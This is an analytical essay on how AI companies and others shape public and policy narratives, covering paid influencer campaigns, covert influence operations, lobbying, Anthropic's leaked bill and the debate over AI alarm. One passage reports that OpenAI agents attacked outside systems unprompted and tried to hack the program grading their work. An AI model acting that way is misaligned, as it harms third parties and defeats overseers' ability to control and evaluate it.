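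An influencer marketing company that pays by results has to know which influencer brought in each reader. It can do this by giving each one a different link, and those links can reveal the company's involvement to outsiders. Dowdell reconstructed the system in four steps:

1. He looked for X posts with shortened links that passed through similar intermediate addresses. A reader who clicked usually went from a bit.ly link to an address at mycreator.studio, and then to the promoted article, almost instantly.
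2. The mycreator.studio address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links of this kind, most of them about subjects other than AI.
3. He connected the address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Many of the links ended at pages with "urban_legend" in the web address as the source of the traffic. In 2022 WIRED had also identified another domain that Urban Legend used, and links from that domain had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021.
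4. He sorted the links by destination and treated each promoted page as one campaign. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, the latest of which ended on 10 November.

The evidence of payment is less direct. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023 included terms promising creators fees for "Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer, who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links, invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. An influencer whose followers ignored a link might have earned nothing from it, which is one reason "likely paid" is more accurate than "paid".

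| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers shared links that passed through one tracking address | The links themselves | Shown |
| Urban Legend ran the tracking | Its name in the final web addresses, and the earlier domain | Very likely |
| Urban Legend paid the influencers | Its 2023 terms, and one influencer's invitation | Likely, but inferred for most individuals |
| Build American AI sponsored a campaign | One post that carried an advertising label and mentioned the group | Good for that campaign only |
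| Nvidia sponsored a campaign | Articles and links that served its interests | Unproven |

Several campaigns promoted the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia's letter on models that anyone can download, or an interview with Jensen Huang. Nvidia would benefit from all of these campaigns, but others might too. The Trump administration supported the chip sales, and a political group could have paid to defend that policy. Some campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), published in the trade publication Cybernews, uses the word "allegedly" when reporting the findings.

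Some of the promoted articles were probably paid for too. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in the campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece supporting the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who followed an influencer's recommendation to one of these articles might have thought two independent sources agreed, when the same sponsor could have paid both.

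The campaigns did not have a single industry message. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend works for many clients, sometimes with conflicting aims, so one can't identify the sponsor from its involvement alone. The company declined to comment.

### Data-centre advertising

By late summer, Build American AI had turned its attention to local opposition to data centres. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the group began a multimillion-dollar campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas but did not disclose the exact amount. The group blamed "the loudest and most extreme voices" and said that driving investment away would lead to job losses, weaken communities and undermine America's ability to lead.

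Opposition extended beyond the extremes. Wilkins cites an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, a larger share than in March.

Local opposition to data centres is separate from advanced AI risk, but the two debates are connected because developers need data centres to train and run more powerful models. Residents who block a data centre over electricity bills might slow AI development slightly, and an advertisement that changes their minds about jobs might speed it up. Neither side needs to discuss advanced AI risk, so the backers of the data-centre campaign can promote the industry's growth without having to defend the safety of its products.

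### Covert messages against the industry

Some hidden campaigns oppose American AI companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably originated in China.

The first group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese but asked for comments in English. They also requested comic strips, based on a regional newspaper's reporting, about the prices that power companies pay to secure enough electricity for periods of high demand. They posted the results on X through apparently fake accounts, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

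The second group produced comments and cartoons about tariffs and American ambitions to dominate technology. OpenAI connected it to other X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. The two sets of accounts had reposted or quoted some of the same material. Most of the accounts spreading the false claim had few or no followers.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed either operation. OpenAI placed both in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence campaigns spread, because they had stayed on one platform and had not spread among real users. It found no evidence that they had changed public opinion.

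OpenAI has an obvious interest in the subject. It needs more data centres, it was one of the targets, and it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" in the same report. Outsiders can look at the posts on X, but only OpenAI has the account records and prompts it used to judge who wrote them. It can also detect only operators who use its models. But a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would have had little reason to stress that almost nobody engaged with the posts.

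WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the idea of China paying local activists to oppose data centres was spreading among wealthy Silicon Valley investors "despite a lack of evidence". One fund manager said on a popular technology podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign.

OpenAI's findings do not support that theory. Its investigators found fake accounts that copied an existing American complaint, and did not identify payments to any local group. Whether the complaint about electricity prices is right does not depend on who repeats it. Calling the opponents foreign agents lets investors dismiss a view held by most Americans without answering it.

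## How do company narratives reach policymakers?

Companies also take their accounts of AI directly to policymakers. Suppose a congressional aide has a month to draft a bill on testing powerful AI models and knows little about how testing works. A leading company has already published a policy framework, so she starts from its list of dangers and remedies. Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider is called agenda-setting. When she asks how the models behave in tests, the company chooses what to tell her. Its lobbyist then offers a draft bill that would save her weeks of work.

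The policymaker's other sources may also have ties to the company. The university laboratory whose report she reads may depend on the company's money or computers. At the hearing, one of the company's engineers testifies, and the committee defers to him because he builds the technology. If the bill passes, a government agency has to turn it into detailed rules. The agency publishes a proposal and must consider the written comments it receives, including the company's.

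Dickinson notes that agencies turn to experts in the industries they regulate partly because they lack expertise of their own. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, discusses borrowing company staff and setting up advisory councils but finds drawbacks in both. It warns against letting private companies become the only judges of what regulators know.

### Beliefs and incentives

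A company can change what an official believes or what the official stands to gain or lose. For example, an aide might come to believe that testing rules would let China overtake America, while a senator might still think the rules are sensible but vote against them because a super PAC might fund his opponent. Independent scientific advice might help the aide, but the senator's problem calls for limits on political money.

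Real cases are often harder to classify. Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have benefited Mistral. His incentives had changed, but his new work may also have persuaded him that the rules were bad.

A narrative can also change officials' incentives by persuading voters. A legislator who privately dismisses the danger of AI may still support safety tests if most of her constituents want them.

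### What policy experts described in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and think-tank experts, four of them from Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

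| Route | Interviews that named it as important | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Beliefs |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 | Either |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 | Beliefs |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | Beliefs |
| Status of company experts and executives | 7 | Beliefs |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Beliefs, or incentives through voters |
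| Donations and gifts | 4 | Incentives |

Interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would make America lose the AI race with China. They also steered discussions toward engineering details, which their staff knew best. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, when "it feels like you're just losing". Voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, gave legislators a ready-made idea of what regulation should look like.

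Executives' status influenced some politicians partly through flattery, because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". One interviewee said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and presented "the builders" as the people who understood AI. Company experts often do know more, but the former staffer recalled a hearing at which people from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful knowledge with points that suited their employer.

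The counts show which routes these experts considered important, but not how much each one changed policy. Wei showed the interviewees a list of possible routes before asking which mattered, so the list probably influenced their answers. The ranking may also be out of date. In early 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, experts in only four interviews named donations as important.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues stress that influence alone is not capture. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

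Agenda-setting may not lead to any law. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) suggested that company leaders' sweeping proposals might fail because Congress often deadlocks on technology policy. That outcome would hurt companies that want new rules and benefit those that prefer existing law.

### Evidence in public comments

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the tactic behind what Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in public comments. They collected responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing short comments, near-copies and mass-campaign letters. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled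 by hand.

A business comment of typical length cited only about four sources, which suggests that companies were not trying to overwhelm regulators with evidence. Comments of the same length from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many, and those from trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

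Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil-society groups, compared with 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but a company can supply information without citing anything, for example by describing unpublished tests of its own model that a regulator could not easily check. The team also excluded reports attached to submissions, which are one obvious way to overload an agency. It was less able to detect organisations citing themselves when the source was a website, a category that could include company blog posts and technical reports.

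The study's title comes from a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen a government's choices, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. Tran and colleagues placed civil-society groups in the first category because they cited many kinds of source. That seems too generous, since a group can cite many kinds of source in favour of a single policy. The researchers did not record which policies the comments supported.

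Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. They cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

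### Do laws echo the stories?

Researchers have also looked for company narratives in news coverage and in laws. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they considered mechanisms of capture. These were most often accompanied by narratives that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape or harms the national interest. The team did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. News articles also over-represent influence that journalists can see.

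Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three visions of AI's future, using one text for each:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity and calls for a global "off switch".
- The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" presents technology and free markets as the route to abundance.
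- The Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on present injustices and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

Of the three texts, only Andreessen's is by someone with a large financial stake in AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text described, who would win or lose, what role science would play and how much choice people would have. They found that all three treated the future as more or less fixed unless society adopted the writer's remedy.

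They then argued that governments make similar assumptions, which narrow the policies they consider. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for regulating a model, based on the assumption that more computing means more danger. President Trump's administration wrote in an order that America must "act decisively to retain global leadership". In their view, governments that assume they know where AI is heading are less likely to plan to adjust their rules as evidence comes in.

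The resemblance can't show that the stories influenced the laws. Officials may have chosen a computing threshold simply because computing is easy to measure. Biden's order also came out before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text, though the institute's ideas are much older. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved.

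### Anthropic's confidential bill

Companies' responses to a draft law show more precisely what they want, and they often want different things. When Massachusetts considered an AI safety bill, Anthropic praised the state senate's version, while OpenAI objected to its wording and recommended a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

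Anthropic published a safety framework in June 2026 that would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main terms:

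- **Blocking a model:** The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.
- **Testing:** Independent evaluators would register with the department and check companies' models. The companies could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.
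- **State laws:** The bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for the evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

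The court test drew the angriest response. Judges would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought a court order restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the bill than under existing law. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set safety standards under the bill, so only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI improved.

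Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. There is also a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government could otherwise use its safety powers to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thought Anthropic had this danger in mind because the executive branch had targeted it. But a court could guard against abuse without the other restrictions. Letting evaluators certify themselves does not protect companies from a hostile government.

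An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's draft AI safety bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After criticism of the bill, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

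The first answer is only partly convincing. The draft replaced the framework's "significant risk" with "foreseeable" and "imminent" risk, which is a harder test to meet. A legislator who knew Anthropic mainly as the company that wanted governments to block dangerous AI might have assumed that its bill would make blocking it easy. The company's reputation could therefore have helped a weaker bill gain support, though there is no evidence that any legislator was misled.

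Critics read the text, publicly explained their objections and won a promise of changes within days, so the case does not amount to narrative capture. They could do this only because somebody leaked the draft. A confidential draft can influence legislators before anyone outside the discussions can respond.

### Separating narrative from lobbying and expertise

A law that matches a company's wishes doesn't prove that the company caused it, let alone that a story persuaded anyone. An investigator would need evidence that favours one explanation over the others.

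| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrative changed officials' beliefs | Officials who heard the story change their position even though the company never lobbied or funded them | Only officials whom the company lobbied change their position |
| Lobbying or money changed their incentives | Votes follow donations or job offers, while private views stay the same | Officials hold the same view after leaving office, when they have nothing to gain |
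| Expertise informed them | Officials respond to facts that independent specialists confirm, however anyone presents them | The same facts lead to different decisions when the frame changes |

Private records would help most in showing how company narratives reach policymakers. If an aide's memo repeats a distinctive mistake from a company's story, the aide probably got it from that story or from someone who had heard it, whereas an accurate fact could have come from anywhere. Copied wording in a bill is weaker evidence that an aide believes the story, since the aide may have pasted in a lobbyist's text to save time.

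An experiment could separate the effect of narrative from that of expertise. A legislature's research service could randomly assign staff to read one of two briefings on a proposed safety test, both containing the same facts. One would present the test as a handicap in the race with China and the other as ordinary product safety. If the two groups recommended different rules, the framing would be the likely cause, but tracing its effect on an actual law would require records of how legislators reached their decision.

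In September 2026, a narrative about AI risk may have influenced Congress. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that warnings from a researcher leaving Anthropic had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The researcher had said that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The timing fits, but senators were already working on the bill, and a series of incidents with AI systems that summer had given them other reasons to act. The researcher was also criticising the industry, so even if the warnings did change votes, that would not show that a company's own narrative had done the same.

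## Is alarm about AI also an industry narrative?

Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies just as reassurance does, even when the people giving them sound hostile to the industry. They give three reasons. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Talk of future disaster distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and pollution from data centres. And a frightened government may pass rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot.

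The people who make these claims want very different things. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, accept all three premises and want governments to enforce existing laws against AI companies. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press and public figures exaggerate the threat from a marginal group (the "folk devils"). In their view, the panic about AI inverts this pattern because the people who spread it run and finance the companies that make the supposed threat.

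David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, focuses on the third premise and wants lighter rules. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Like Luccioni and LaCroix, he sees a panic, a word he used in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

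Sacks argues that talk of safety helps companies obtain rules, but *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues nearly the opposite. It says that companies present evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as answers to worries about safety, and that these tools also help the companies resist regulation. Both arguments could be right about different companies, or about one company that offers a weak rule to prevent a strong one. But a critic who uses both without saying which applies can treat any outcome as proof.

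### Does fear sell AI?

Luccioni and LaCroix call alarm about AI "sophisticated marketing hype". They support this with headlines and an argument about what warnings imply, but they do not measure any effect on sales or investment. The effect probably depends on the audience.

Ordinary customers are the least likely to respond well to alarm about AI. Nearly half of the people in the King's College London survey would rather avoid AI. Anthropic also left loss of control out of its commercials, which suggests that it did not expect fear to sell chatbots.

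Investors may react differently, because a technology that could destroy the world could presumably also take over a large part of its economy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested another commercial motive, that a race costing billions may not make the best sales pitch. That would give companies a reason to slow down and save money, which is a different motive from advertising their power.

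Amodei himself provides the best evidence that a reputation for safety benefits an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew it for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this reputation gives Anthropic an advantage in recruiting. But Anthropic could gain that advantage by taking visible precautions, without predicting a catastrophe.

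Warnings also have political downsides. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a "monumental political liability".

The warnings are also older than the products, so they could hardly have begun as advertising for chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book about losing control of AI, in 2014, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

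Fear of AI did, however, help to create OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both warned about superintelligence before they helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and Amodei says he helped to start Anthropic because he wanted to reduce the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, and suggests that ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. This is convincing for the boom as a whole, in which funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But it overlooks the founders who built AI partly because they feared what others would build. Alarm can lead to investment in this way without anyone being deceptive.

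An impressive claim can also be true. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI attacked systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that also tried to hack the program grading their work. He fears that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

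Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling such agents "rogue" presents OpenAI's security failure as a quirk of the machine. This is one of their better points, because a dramatic story about AI can make people forget who was running it. But the two accounts are compatible, since the agents did something OpenAI had not requested and OpenAI was still responsible for containing them.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

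A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A philosopher's reply, *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion takes attention from other problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

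Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, a second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

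The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Bold figures remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | +0.12 |
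| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, though the change was small and was not significant when the third experiment used a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of those harms, which narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

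This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening stories make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since each participant read the headlines only once. People can also rate both dangers as very serious, whereas newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

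Swoboda and colleagues examine those institutional effects by dividing the distraction argument into claims about investment, executives' influence, companies' public statements and legislation. For each claim, they ask whether the supposed effect exists, whether warnings caused it and whether it would distract anyone. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

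AI executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but warnings about extinction are not needed to explain it, since executives in other industries have had similar influence while playing down dangers. Some OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Such agreements would make little sense if the company wanted as much alarm as possible. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed mainly at catastrophic risk.

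One governor's decisions are weak evidence of how legislators elsewhere behave. Luccioni and LaCroix believe that alarm distracts people, but they unintentionally provide broader evidence against this. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterms, and that San Francisco, New York state and Thailand were among the places that temporarily halted construction. This happened in a year when warnings of catastrophe were unusually prominent.

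Distraction may be more common inside companies and research institutes. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's website has mentioned risk far more often than ethics. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some efforts compete, because removing bias from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control. A laboratory with ten researchers has to divide them between the two problems.

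### Would the rules keep out smaller rivals?

Rules can hurt small companies when every company must spend roughly the same amount to comply. If a safety audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit. A start-up with $20 million would spend half.

Sacks made this argument after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November 2026. Amodei had outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that this would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

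How much a small company would pay depends on whom the law covers. In October Sacks criticised the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

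He has a point about fixed thresholds, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will exceed limits that only the largest could reach when legislators set them. Congress could solve this by raising the threshold regularly. Luccioni and LaCroix also say that the burden on small developers depends on how legislators design the rules. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so an exemption could leave a real danger unregulated.

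A rule can fall hardest on small firms without being regulatory capture. Hygiene inspections cost a café a larger share of its sales than they cost a restaurant chain, but they still protect customers. To prove capture, Sacks would also have to show that Amodei's rules would serve the large companies at the public's expense.

The speed limits are harder to judge. Amodei suggests a wait of 60–90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A wait that applied only to the leaders could let their rivals catch up, but one that applied to everybody might keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic at or near the front. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant this to reassure companies that might otherwise refuse, but it is also what a critic would expect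 a market leader to want. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) says the call for pacing might be both sincere and strategically useful to the leading companies.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, saying the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process to replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from their products (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

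Even if two companies would both prefer to go slowly, each will keep racing unless it can rely on the other to slow down too. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law, so companies that sincerely want to slow down together may need the government's permission. A cartel would want the same permission. One way to tell them apart is by who sets the limit, because a published limit that a government can change is much less useful to a cartel than a private agreement.

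In November, Amodei answered the complaint about liability. He wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than federal rules in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These positions would help Anthropic less than its October draft, which would have overridden some state rules. Amodei also argued that liability alone could not ensure safety. He is probably right about the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

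Until recently, industry mostly pushed against regulation rather than promoting alarm about AI. In the news coverage from 2023 to 2025 that Birhane and colleagues studied, the usual industry narrative was that regulation stifled innovation. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than rules designed to exclude competitors.

By the end of November 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were all calling for limits or regulation. VandeHei and Allen find this remarkable because most businesses have always fought limits on competition, and they suggest that "maybe we should believe them". But a request for rules is weak evidence of good faith, because George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that an industry will seek rules when it expects to gain from them.

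### Who gives the warnings, and who pays for them?

Many people who warn about AI do not run AI companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Company leaders signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society.

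Some employees are more alarmed than their employers. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A halt would presumably reduce the value of any shares they hold. Employees and former employees may still share assumptions that outsiders would question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

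Companies and their leaders also fund conflicting messages. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, while Andreessen Horowitz backs Leading the Future. On 30 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Altman warned that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it far exceeded human understanding. But Brockman and his wife are among the main donors to Leading the Future's campaign against regulation.

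Philanthropists fund much of the advocacy about advanced AI risk. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders and distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

Some of these donors have had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021.

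Donors with shares in Anthropic could gain if alarm made customers and governments prefer a company known for caution. But the Future of Life Institute has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic along with its rivals. Alarm could therefore either help or harm these donors financially, and even if it only helped them, that would not make the warnings false.

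Philanthropic money could still distort the debate by making some subjects easier to study than others. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded to study present harms, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. A young researcher who could work on either kind of risk may choose the one with more grants. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could not detect this form of distraction.

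If the donors mainly wanted public support for regulation, they might do better to talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public action. Messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern. Some of the team work for groups that want stronger public engagement with AI, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. The result also counts against the idea that predicting extinction is an efficient way for a company to get the rules it wants.

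### What would a sincere company do differently?

One argument for doubting AI companies' alarm is that a company that thought AI could kill everyone would stop building it. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices.

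If he is right, a sincere company should build advanced AI, try to stay ahead and ask for rules that bind everyone. An opportunistic company that is already ahead might do the same, so outsiders have to look at more specific choices to tell the two apart.

| Choice | Sincere company | Opportunist | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting costs | Slows down before its rivals have to | Waits for rules that bind everyone | Delayed training its next model by six weeks, with no law requiring it |
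| Inviting scrutiny | Lets outsiders see its work and report problems | Prefers weak or friendly evaluators | Committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but drafted a bill that let evaluators certify themselves |
| Private lobbying | Asks for the same protections in private as in public | Asks for weaker ones | Circulated a bill that made it harder to block a model than its published framework had suggested |
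| Deciding when to stop | Names the evidence that would make it stop and lets others enforce the decision | Keeps the decision to itself | Has a policy on when to slow down, which it can revise |

This record is mixed. Anthropic lost something by delaying six weeks, but the delay was short, and the company may also gain from the publicity. The draft bill is more troubling because Anthropic did not expect the public to read it. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot enforce a commitment that depends on what the company privately believes.

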